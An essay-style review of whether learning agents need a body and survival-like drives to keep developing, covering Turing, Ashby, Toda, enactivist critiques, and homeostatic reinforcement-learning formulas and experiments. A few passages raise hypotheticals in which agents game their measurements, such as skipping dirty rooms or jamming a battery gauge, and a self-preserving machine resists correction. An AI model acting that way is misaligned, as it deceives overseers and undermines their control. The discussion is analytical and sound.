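# Do learning agents need a body and survival-like drives to keep developing their capabilities?

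## What is being claimed, and what do "body", "drive" and "keep developing" mean?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive science have long asked whether a learning machine needs a body and something like a survival instinct. Animals learn by moving about and sensing the world, while also having to eat, keep warm and avoid injury. Some researchers think an artificial system needs something similar to keep acquiring new abilities by itself once its designers have stopped teaching it. Others object that software with no body and nothing like hunger already improves, or that a machine with a drive to keep itself going may resist correction by people. Much of the disagreement arises because different authors use "embodied" and "drive" to mean quite different things.

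Two machines serve as examples. One is a cleaning robot that drives around an office, picks up drink cans and returns to a charging station. Its battery runs down, and its wheels and motors wear out. The other is a software agent that writes computer programs, runs them against tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It has no moving parts and runs on a server that somebody else maintains.

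Both are agents, which are systems that observe an environment, choose actions and then face the results. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, such as one point for each can in the bin or each test that a program passes. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the total reward it can expect over time. Engineers usually count later rewards a little less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent receives no more reward once it reaches a terminal state, from which it can never act again, such as when the robot has fallen down a lift shaft or an administrator has deleted the coding agent and every copy of it.

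Continued development means acquiring new abilities after the designers have stopped supplying tasks, data or training. For example, a robot is developing if it works out, without an engineer's help, how to nudge doors open and then how to wedge them so that it can get back to its charger. Mapping a new floor of the building doesn't count, because the robot is using an ability it already has. The coding agent is harder to classify. If engineers write harder tests every week and the agent passes them, it improves, but the engineers are still supplying the tasks. Those tests are an external evaluator, meaning an outside score or judgement that determines what counts as better. An agent doesn't have to learn everything to meet this standard, as long as its set of skills keeps growing in some direction.

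Turing (1950) illustrated this by comparing an idea given to a machine with a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", so that one idea would lead to enough others to form a whole theory. He did not prove that it could, and he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

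### What counts as a body

In the loosest sense, an agent is embodied if its actions change its environment and it senses those changes. The environment may be entirely digital. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) uses the term this broadly, and its example is a router that senses the traffic in a telecommunication network, directs it and learns from the results. The coding agent also has a body under this definition.

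In a stricter sense, a body is physical, has sensors and actuators, and is subject to weight and friction. The cleaning robot has such a body, but the coding agent does not. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* adds that a physical body is constantly exposed to physical forces, energy loss and possible damage. This makes the engineering harder, though physics can sometimes reduce the need for control. For example, engineers have built walking machines that need no electronic control.

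In the strictest sense of "body", damage to the body must impair the agent itself. Suppose the cleaning robot's learning program runs in a data centre and steers the chassis by radio. If the chassis falls downstairs, an engineer can connect the program to a new one, with everything it has learned intact. If the program instead runs inside the chassis and nobody has a copy, the fall may destroy it. Both robots have physical bodies, but only the second has a vulnerable one. Authors who argue from the fragility of animals need this sense of "body", and a robot arm whose program is backed up on a server does not have a body in this sense.

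### What counts as a drive

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to keep functioning. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, gives blood sugar as an example. Tissues starve below about 0.06 per cent glucose, and other harm follows above about 0.18 per cent. When the level drops towards the lower limit, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, and appetite rises. When it climbs too far, insulin makes the liver take glucose back. The corresponding variables for the cleaning robot are battery charge and motor temperature.

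Keeping them in range takes time away from work. The chapter on *Embodied Cognitive Science* describes a can-collecting robot that spends so long at its charger that more cans pile up than it could ever clear. Such a robot is not self-sufficient, and neither is one powered by a cable.

A drive is a built-in motivational signal that the agent did not choose and that pushes its behaviour in some direction. Engineers write all such signals, so what separates one kind from another is the quantity from which the signal comes:

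- A **survival drive** depends on the agent's own continued functioning. A reward that falls as the battery nears empty is a simple case.
- **Intrinsic motivation** depends on the agent's own learning or options. Curiosity is the familiar form: the robot might earn reward whenever it gets better at predicting how objects roll. Another form is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. A robot in the middle of a room has more of it than a robot stuck under a sofa.
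- **A designer's goal** depends on an outside task, such as cans in the bin or tests passed.

A robot rewarded only for collecting cans will probably also learn to recharge, because it can't collect cans with a flat battery. Collecting cans is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and recharging is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps with collecting cans. To an observer, this robot may look just like one with a survival drive.

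### The separate claims

The thesis that learning agents need a body and a stake in survival runs together at least three claims.

Grounding is the connection between an internal symbol or representation and the thing it stands for. The grounding claim is that an agent's representations get this connection from sensory experience. On this view, the coding agent can use the word "stairs" correctly in a sentence and still lack the connection to actual stairs that the robot gets through its cameras.

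The acting claim is that an agent can learn things by acting that it cannot learn by observing. For example, an agent can learn which lines of code tend to occur together by reading thousands of finished programs, but it finds out what a line does when it deletes the line and runs the program again.

The stakes claim, which is about motivation, is that an agent will keep learning only if its continued functioning depends on how it behaves and it has a drive that registers this.

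Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A system that only watches video, with no control over the camera, might have well-grounded representations, so the grounding claim could hold even if acting added nothing. The coding agent gets whatever benefit acting provides, with no physical senses and no stake in the outcome. A software agent might have to pay for its server out of what its programs earn, and its owner might erase it when the money runs out. If it had a drive that tracked its balance, it would meet the requirements of the stakes claim without ever sensing a physical object. Conversely, the cleaning robot with its program on board can have a breakable body but no survival drive, if it is rewarded only for cans.

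Animals are little help in separating the claims, because every animal senses, acts and can die. Paolo and colleagues cite the observation that every known form of intelligence has a body. Every known form also has a metabolism and ancestors, so the observation alone cannot show which of these matters for learning.

A body or a drive could be useful, sufficient or necessary for continued development, and each of these claims needs different evidence. Suppose that a battery-linked reward doubles the number of skills a cleaning robot learns in a month. The reward is useful, but it may not be sufficient, since the robot might simply stop at twenty skills instead of ten. It may not be necessary either, since a curiosity reward might have worked just as well. Side-by-side experiments can show that a drive is useful. An agent that kept developing once it had the drive would be evidence that the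 drive is sufficient, at least for that design and environment. Showing that a drive is necessary requires an argument covering every possible design, however many agents succeed with it, and a single agent that kept developing without the drive would refute the claim.

### Where the ideas came from

Turing proposed that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it, rather than program an adult mind. Part of the education would consist of reward and punishment. A reward signal would make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He noted that this does not assume that the machine has feelings. If the teacher has no other channel, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive, so Turing wanted a separate "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language, for instructions.

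Turing did not think that the child machine needed legs or eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. But Keller had touch, movement and hunger, so her case is evidence that education doesn't require sight or hearing, but it doesn't settle whether education requires a body. Turing was undecided, and thought that researchers should try both abstract work such as chess and giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy.

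Ashby, a British psychiatrist, linked behaviour to survival by calling it adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, within their physiological limits. A kitten meeting its first fire may sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where the fire keeps its skin comfortably warm, and moves when the fire burns higher or lower. For Ashby, learning is the change from the kitten's behaviour to the cat's.

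He also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as an electromagnetic device with four "ultrastable" units that an experimenter could couple in different ways. An ultrastable unit absorbs ordinary disturbances through fixed feedback. When a disturbance pushes the unit past its limits, the unit changes its own settings until it finds some that restore stability.

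The homeostat shows how a threat to stability can produce learning, and why the learning might end. Once the variables are back within limits, nothing in the mechanism causes further change. A cat with a reliable fire, for example, has no homeostatic reason to learn anything else about fires. Ashby raised a related doubt when he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He replied only that his definition of adaptation was meant mainly for simpler creatures. A homeostatic drive can therefore keep development going only if the world keeps producing disturbances that the agent's old habits cannot handle, or if something else in the agent drives it to keep learning.

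The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda's "fungus-eater" is an imaginary robot that mines uranium on another planet and gets its energy from wild fungus. It first appeared in the *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* in August 1961 and reached a wider readership in 1962. Roboticists later adopted it as the model of a machine that looks after itself, and Pfeifer (1994) named real robots "New Fungus Eaters" after it. But Toda's robot has no survival drive. According to *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967), its one final goal is to collect as much uranium as possible, and it will starve if starving yields more ore.

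The simplest version of the game shows when that happens. The robot walks along a chain of forks and uses one unit of energy at each stage. With probability *p*, a stage has a fungus on one branch and a piece of ore on the other, so the robot can take only one of them. A fungus supplies *a* units of energy. Giving up one piece of ore to eat therefore lets the robot walk *a* more stages, which give it, on average, *p* × *a* more chances to collect ore. If *p* is 1/5 and a fungus supplies three units, the product is 0.6. Eating then loses more ore than it gains, so the best policy is to ignore food and walk until the energy runs out. If a fungus supplies ten units, the product is 2, and the best policy is to eat.

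When the robot has a fixed lifespan and the product is above 1, it should first store enough fungus to last until the end and then collect only ore. Early in the trip, it would look obsessed with staying alive. Toda and Miyamae stress that its survival has value only as a means of collecting ore.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revived the case for bodies in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He argued that a robot can behave intelligently by connecting sensing to action fairly directly, with no detailed central model of the world. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces a passage in which Brooks remarked that critics often took him to reject representation altogether. His companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), made embodiment and situatedness the two cornerstones of the new approach.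 Situatedness means that an agent gets its information about the world through its own sensors.

Part of his argument came from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates only about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he concluded that moving and sensing must have been the hard part. This is suggestive, but how long something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer, and the argument does not concern survival drives. A reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, held that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which experiments cost much less. This is a point about research method, so a researcher could accept it and still believe that intelligence needs a physical body.

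Continued development became a research programme of its own around 2000. In "Autonomous mental development by robots and animals" (*Science*, 2001), Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed that engineers write a developmental program before they know which tasks the machine will meet. The machine would then build up its skills through its own sensors and effectors. Unlike Turing's teacher, who could plan the lessons, these engineers have no task list, so something else has to steer what the machine learns. Developmental robotics, the field that took up this aim, has tried signals tied to energy and physical integrity as guides, as well as signals tied to novelty and learning progress.

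Paolo and colleagues say that agents should learn from the real world, evolve without human intervention and "prioritize their continued existence". The last requirement needs a separate argument, because Paolo and colleagues' own router could sense, act and learn without any reward for staying switched on.

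## Why would an agent need something at stake in order to keep learning?

Several authors have supplied parts of the argument that Paolo and colleagues leave out. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The goals and training that designers supply eventually run out, or stop fitting a world that has changed in ways nobody foresaw.
2. An agent that keeps developing after that must judge for itself what matters, because it can't learn everything and nobody is telling it what to learn next.
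3. In organisms, this judgement rests on staying alive. Food matters to an animal because the animal will die without it.
4. An artificial agent therefore needs an equivalent. Its continued functioning must depend on what it does, and it must have a drive that registers this.

The conclusion follows from the other three statements only if we also assume that an agent could have no way to judge what matters except by what keeps it alive. Authors who think a stake in survival merely helps an agent learn don't need this assumption, but those who think the stake is necessary have to defend it.

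### When the designers' goals run out

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning largely neglects situations that nobody anticipated. It borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and what is now called Knightian uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty that people can measure, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Knightian uncertainty concerns events that nobody could have given a probability, because nobody had thought of them. Before someone invented the wheel, for example, nobody could discuss how likely its invention was.

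Engineers usually collect problems, add the variations they can think of, train one policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then release it into a world that keeps changing. Lehman and colleagues call this "anticipate-and-train". A self-driving car trained this way may have trouble with traffic lights carried in the back of a trailer. In January 2025, they thought it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect a car trained only on American roads to drive in Britain without further training. Human drivers can do this, though uncomfortably. Training harder on the foreseen cases can even make an agent more brittle, because it comes to rely on the world staying the same.

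Lehman and colleagues draw a contrast with evolution. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread so well that they clogged water pipes. The researchers attribute this kind of robustness to "diversify-and-filter," in which evolution keeps producing new variants and the ones that can't persist die out.

This is good evidence that supplied training eventually stops being enough, but weaker evidence that supplied goals do. A driver's goal of arriving without hitting anyone is the same in London as in Los Angeles, and only the skills need to change. An agent could therefore keep learning without needing a new goal.

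Filtering also doesn't require the things being filtered to have a survival drive. Lehman and colleagues say that science and market competition work in much the same way as evolution, and scientific theories have no such drive. They see no reason why machine learning could not use diversify-and-filter methods too, and they say they are not sceptics of algorithmic intelligence.

The claim that an agent must judge for itself what matters has an older source in the frame problem, the question of how an agent picks out the few facts that bear on what it is doing from a practically endless supply. Suppose the cleaning robot moves from an office to a hospital. It could learn about the floor wax, the visitors' shoes, the lift timetable or the syringe under the bed. A rule listing the relevant facts would need a further rule for when to apply it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that labelling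 meaningless facts as relevant only adds more meaningless facts. Whatever makes the robot attend to the syringe will also guide what it becomes good at, so a defender of the argument has to show that only a stake in survival can direct the robot's attention to what matters.

### What the machine would stand to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, note that intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals those are. The two neuroscientists think an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal" of self-preservation. A robot doesn't need this goal while people keep it charged, cool and repaired. They therefore propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot can be injured and can detect the injury. Science News' *A will to survive might take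 AI to the next level* gives the example of a cut through the robot's skin that endangers the parts inside and prompts a repair. Man and Damasio suspect that such a robot might find ways of protecting itself that no engineer had programmed, so that its basic goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

They argue more that something like homeostasis would be useful than that it is necessary. A machine that had it "might" acquire a new source of motivation, and they expect such a machine to work better across a range of environments. They ask whose goals a machine pursues, but that question applies to their own design too, since engineers would have chosen the meta-goal. A soft body also doesn't put the learner itself at risk if its program runs on a server.

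Sungwoo Lee, Karl Friston and colleagues made a more modest proposal in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026, which they call "interoceptive AI" after interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, they reason that outside cues may vanish or change their meaning, while an agent always has access to its internal condition. When the cleaning robot arrives at the hospital, its old landmarks are useless, but a low battery still means what it did in the office. The robot can use it to judge which of the unfamiliar objects are worth learning about. This is a plausible reason why a drive would help in a changing world, but the drive needn't replace the designers' goals. The researchers' example is a planetary rover that suspends work when its battery or temperature becomes unsafe, so that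 it can complete its mission later.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Damasio, try to derive the pressure to learn from two conditions named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events there can change its sensors, actuators or policy. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. No reset can bring the agent back from these states, whereas in many reinforcement-learning experiments an agent that "dies" starts the next round.

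In rough outline, their derivation starts from the observation that some changes are much harder to undo than others. Putting the lid back on a glass jar is easier than repairing a smashed one. Losing the ability to act is the extreme case. Machines run down and wear out, so an agent must keep using energy to avoid that loss, and it therefore needs a homeostatic drive. Over a long period in an open-ended world, it can't know which threats are coming, so it does best to keep many options open, which the paper measures as empowerment. To do that, it has to learn what causes what, including how its own condition and the behaviour of other agents affect what it can do later. Knowledge of causes transfers to new situations better than memorised responses to old ones.

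They also describe a signal that would trigger learning in the agent. The agent predicts whether it will be able to keep going. If the prediction gets worse and none of the actions it knows improves the prediction, the result is "stress", which makes its policy and its model of the world more open to revision. A cleaning robot that finds its usual route to the charger blocked would try the detours it knows. If those failed, it would start changing habits it had kept for months. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, such an agent can begin learning before the damage occurs, because it responds to a prediction.

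The derivation is weakest at the step from the two conditions to the drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that the conditions "necessitate" a homeostatic drive, but the conditions describe the agent's situation, and a drive is part of its design. A breakable robot rewarded only for cans lacks the drive, though it probably won't last long unless somebody maintains it. The conditions therefore don't create a drive, but they give engineers a reason to add one to a robot that must look after itself.

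Elsewhere they write cautiously about what embodiment "can" or "may" produce, and they name other objectives that could replace empowerment. They also don't require a physical body. An experimenter could create both conditions in a simulation by blurring an agent's vision as its energy falls, weakening its motors with use, or limiting how much it can compute at each step. The coding agent would meet both conditions if its mistakes could corrupt its memory or program and it had no backup.

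*AGI Needs Hunger*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will require" an internal need for energy, or "artificial hunger", to direct its own learning. AGI here means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Current systems optimise objectives set from outside and are under no pressure of their own to persist or adapt, whereas every living thing must keep acting to stay alive.

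A machine with guaranteed power and no drive to persist would show that an agent can keep learning with nothing at stake, if it continued to choose what to learn and then learned it. Some researchers have instead started with machines that can run out of energy. The preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization* describes giving Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a finite energy budget that it uses up as it generates text. The hypothesis is that vulnerability can bring about agency. Even a clear success would not show whether a model with unlimited energy could develop agency in another way.

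*Energentic Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to machines without reliable power or cooling. A robot that ignores its energy level under those conditions will soon stop, so the practical case is easy to accept. But the paper also measures intelligence by the ability to persist when energy is scarce, which makes survival essential to intelligence by definition. By that measure, a desert cactus outperforms the coding agent, regardless of which can learn more.

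### Can engineers give a machine goals of its own?

All these proposals let engineers install the drive. Researchers in the enactive tradition of cognitive science doubt that an installed drive could be the machine's own. They see cognition as something an organism does by interacting with its surroundings, rather than as building an internal picture of them. Many also tie cognition closely to life, though *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the name "enactive" for a programme that isn't restricted to that tradition.

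Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, follow Di Paolo in holding that an agent needs a loop of sensing and acting for anything to mean something to it, but that this loop is not enough. A thermostat has such a loop, since it senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off and senses the result. But the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees belongs to the person who set the dial, even though an observer might attribute it to the thermostat.

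They apply the same reasoning to a robot with one input for hunger and another for thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but calling a number "thirst" doesn't make the robot want to drink. The same objection applies to a battery reading that feeds into a reward. In their view, an agent has goals of its own only if it has both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy means that the agent keeps itself in existence through its own activity, as a cell does. Adaptivity means that it regulates its behaviour according to how well it is keeping itself in existence.

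*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) repeats that both are essential for intentional agency, "though not necessarily sufficient", and proposes to approach them by giving machines internal state variables to maintain. Froese and Ziemke's example of the thirsty robot is a reason to doubt that these would be enough.

Froese and Ziemke claim that an agent needs something at stake to have agency and meaning, not to keep learning. They aim to understand natural minds, and they accept that the limitation might not matter for engineering. A robot could keep acquiring skills for decades without caring about any of them, and this would not affect their argument about meaning.

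Jaeger (2023) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that only self-producing (autopoietic) systems are agents. A cell's metabolism makes the proteins and fats that form its enzymes and membranes, which in turn maintain the conditions metabolism needs. The cell's primary goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its objective, data and computer from people. Anyone can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance, so it has nothing at stake.

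Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and an organism must work out what a problem is before solving it. Algorithms live in a "small world" of variables and rules that people have fixed. He thinks an algorithm in a robot is still in a small world, because people also supply the interfaces between the program and the motors. He thinks that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

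Part of this is true by definition. If only self-producing things count as agents, then no program is an agent, however much it learns. Jaeger lists reasoning, problem solving and some explicit forms of learning among the abilities that people can formalise, and he allows that an algorithm may select among tasks without direct human intervention. But he denies that it can set its own goals, use common sense, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what it knows. It may be impossible to test whether a program's goals are really its own, but researchers can test how well it uses common sense and deals with ambiguity, so they can check his claims about those abilities against the systems that have appeared since 2023.

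### From animals to machines

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from how organisms got their values, by having to stay alive, to how artificial agents must get theirs. No designer gave animals their goals, so whatever they value had to come through survival and reproduction. Engineers, however, can give an artificial agent goals directly. Lehman and colleagues point out that a jumbo jet already outdoes birds in speed and cargo without having to flap its wings or find its own food.

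The statement about organisms is also too simple. Some organisms sacrifice themselves, and Jaeger explains most of these cases by the benefit to their offspring, relatives or other members of their species. If he is right, an animal's values don't ultimately serve its own survival, and a faithful copy of animal motivation would not put self-preservation first.

It is also not obvious that hunger makes an animal learn. AlphaGalileo gives the example of a hungry animal that returns to a food source it already knows, while a well-fed one is freer to explore. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents that head straight for food when their energy is low and vary their behaviour otherwise. If new abilities come mostly from exploring, an agent may acquire most of them when nothing is threatening it. Those who think an agent needs something at stake can reply that the well-fed animal explores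 because it will be hungry again. That may be true, but they would need evidence that the prospect of hunger, rather than something else such as curiosity, moves the animal to explore.

An agent can't learn from its own death, so it needs earlier warnings, such as pain and hunger. Animals inherit these from ancestors that survived when less sensitive rivals did not. A new machine has no such ancestors. Its designers could build in these warnings, but it would then depend on them to foresee what is dangerous. They could instead build thousands of varied machines and copy the ones that last. Selection would then replace much of the learning, and no individual machine would need to learn what kills it. A single machine might also learn from near misses or from seeing other machines fail, but only if it already has some reason to avoid failing.

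### Survival as one hard goal among others

A critic can accept that trying to survive makes an agent learn, but argue that other goals could do the same. Survival is hard, never ends, and depends on almost everything that happens around the agent, but other goals have these properties too. Suppose the hospital tells its cleaning robot to keep infections down for the next fifty years. The robot will have to cope with new germs, floors and disinfectants, and with its own ageing parts. It will need to stay in working order as a means to that goal, just as Toda's fungus-eater needed to eat. Survival can also be easy. A robot with a reliable charger in a quiet building has no more reason to learn than Ashby's cat beside a reliable fire. On this view, an agent keeps learning because its goal is difficult and long-lasting, whether or not that goal is survival.

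Defenders answer that someone can always swap or remove a supplied goal. If an engineer replaces the robot's instruction about infections with one about drink cans, the robot will ignore germs and be no worse off by its own standards. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an organism's purpose of surviving is inseparable from its body, whereas an AI model is a pattern on hardware that has nothing at stake in whether the model runs. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly holds that hunger matters to a living body without anyone having to interpret it that way, and by this reasoning infections never mattered to the robot.

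This may be correct about what it takes for something to matter to an agent, but it doesn't yet show that an agent needs this to keep learning. While the robot has the infection goal, it has the same incentive to learn whether or not somebody could delete the goal next year.

Defenders have a stronger case when a supplied goal stops fitting the world. The robot will probably receive its goal as a score, such as the number of germs in its samples, and it might keep the score low by no longer sampling the dirty rooms. If nobody checks, this could continue for years. If a robot is wrong about what keeps it running, the error will show sooner, because the robot will start to break down. But that robot also relies on measurements. If it gets reward for a high battery reading, it might learn to jam the gauge, and its battery would then run out without warning.

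The argument about swapping goals also counts against most proposals for giving machines a stake. An engineer can delete a battery-linked reward as easily as a reward for cans, and neither a soft skin nor an energy budget in software prevents this. The drive would be out of the engineer's reach only if it were part of what keeps the machine in existence, as it is in a cell. Jaeger says nobody yet knows what computing architecture would achieve that. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* accepts that the autonomy people seek in AGI implies re-creating an organism's dependence on its environment, but warns that the result, if feasible at all, might be neither controllable nor advantageous.

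## How is a survival drive built, and what have agents learned from one?

Engineers can build a survival drive without settling whether the resulting goals really belong to the machine. They need a number that rises and falls with the machine's condition, and the usual way to compute one comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined reinforcement learning with the kind of regulation that Ashby studied. In their theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to the condition it needs.

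### Turning hunger into a reward

The engineer first chooses the internal variables, such as energy and water, and a set point for each, which is the level the agent should keep. If h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, the drive D is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

with one term for each variable. The engineer also chooses the exponents n and m. When both equal 2, D is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the agent's state and its set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn from this reward, provided that the agent senses its internal levels as well as the world outside.

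Suppose that energy and water both have a set point of 10, and that a meal adds 3 to energy. An agent with energy at 4 and water at 9 has a drive of √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.08. The meal lowers the drive to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so the reward is about +2.92. If energy and water are both at 9, the same meal takes energy to 12, which is past the set point. The drive rises from √2 ≈ 1.41 to √5 ≈ 2.24, and the reward is about −0.82. Because eating is penalized when the agent is nearly full, the engineer doesn't have to write a rule about when to stop.

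Other needs also affect the meal's value. If the agent is as thirsty as it is hungry, in state (4, 4), the meal is worth only about 1.78. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because animals show it. For example, a calcium shortage reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. They also wanted food to be worth more to a hungrier animal. Straight-line distance doesn't achieve this when only one variable is off its set point, because raising energy from 4 to 7 is worth 3, the same as raising it from 7 to 10. Keramati and Gutkin therefore chose exponents with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first meal is worth 27 and the second is worth 9.

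The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is essential here. Without it, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between, because each intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once. For example, an agent that starts with a drive of 6 and is at its set points three steps later earns 6 whether its drive goes 6, 0, 0, 0 or 6, 12, 12, 0, even though it gets much hungrier before it eats on the second route. With γ = 0.9, the first route still earns 6, but the second earns −6 + 0 + 0.81 × 12 = 3.72. Keramati and Gutkin proved that when γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of the deviations from the set points.

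Keeping deviations small is not quite the same as surviving, and the formula has no term for death. An agent that dies gets no more reward, but neither does one that lives on with a drive that never changes. Dying with a drive of 8 therefore scores the same as staying at 8 for good, and an agent that dies with every variable at its set point loses no reward. This reward alone gives a fully charged cleaning robot no reason to avoid a lift shaft. Engineers can fix this by adding damage as another variable or by penalising terminal states, but then they have to anticipate which kinds of damage matter.

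A related problem is how an agent can learn to avoid lethal states without first visiting them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, with no prior learning, and moved one unit up or down at each step. At first, its chance of taking *z* steps in a row in a given direction was only 2⁻ᶻ, so it usually turned back before it had gone far. It then learned that moving away was punishing and moving back was rewarding. After a million steps, it had never been more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the furthest any got from the set point was 61 units. This is a reasonable account of how an agent might learn about dangers that build up gradually, such as overheating, but it doesn't cover dangers that a single step can bring, such as falling down a lift shaft.

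An agent trained this way can also learn to act before a need arises. In earlier experiments, rats received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because a small early deviation from normal temperature prevented a larger one later. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as a similar case, in which the body temporarily leaves its normal temperature because this helps to end an infection sooner.

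### Agents that learned to feed themselves

Yoshida (2018) built simulated agents that used a single internal reward to learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of defining the reward and found that basing it on the change in the drive worked best. A simple baseline rewards the agent for every piece of food it captures. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that Yoshida's group found this reward did not produce homeostatic behaviour. The worked example would lead us to expect this, since such an agent has no reason to stop eating when it is full.

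*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding experiment, with a simulated four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. The robot had to keep its levels of two nutrients, "red" and "blue", near a set point of zero, in a walled area with ten food balls of each colour. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 every twentieth of a second, and eating a ball of the matching colour raised it by 0.1. The robot died if either level went below −1 or above 1. If it started at zero and never ate, it would last about five and a half minutes, while a full run lasted 50 minutes. Nobody programmed it to walk, but it had to move its joints in some useful way to reach food.

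Yoshida and colleagues then borrowed a test from nutritional biology. An animal whose only food has the wrong balance of nutrients must eat too much of one nutrient, go short of the other, or accept some of both. Species differ in how they compromise. The researchers gave all their agents the same reward and changed only their metabolism, for instance by letting a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. The agents reproduced long-term feeding patterns that biologists have recorded in real animals. Changing each nutrient's weight in the reward also changed the pattern, so engineers could use these weights to design an agent's long-term habits.

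The robot did not learn from homeostasis alone, because its reward also included small penalties for tilting its torso and for using a lot of force. These penalties made training easier, but they also added a small goal chosen by the designers. The experiment also provides little evidence about continued development. The robot learned to move around and forage during training, but the researchers fixed its policy before they tested its feeding, so it was no longer learning.

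### A separate learner for each need

A reward that combines every need into one number may be hard to learn from. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single network trained on the combined reward with four smaller networks, each trained on one need. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Each of the smaller networks scored the four possible moves, and the agent made the move with the highest total score.

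Both agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. They could see only the squares around them. Each agent had four needs, whose levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps with no restarts, so it had to learn while these levels were falling.

Engineers usually make a new agent choose random moves for a while so that it discovers what is available. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps, but the team matched or beat the best single networks when the period lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need helps the agent explore for the others, because when thirst determines the next move, the network for hunger learns about places it would not have chosen. This is some evidence that having several needs can make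 an agent explore, even before it is well fed.

To test how well the agents coped with a shock, they also fixed one need at 20 halfway through, 15 units above its set point, so that nothing the agent did could change it. The team of networks kept the other three needs stable, but the single network did not and showed no clear recovery. Part of this difference may come from the drive formula instead of the way the networks learn. With the experiment's values of n = 4 and m = 2, moving one need from 2 units off its set point to 1 unit off earns a reward of 3 when the other needs are satisfied. When another need is stuck 15 units off, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. The single network therefore got almost no reward for looking after the needs it could still control, whereas each network in the team still got its full reward.

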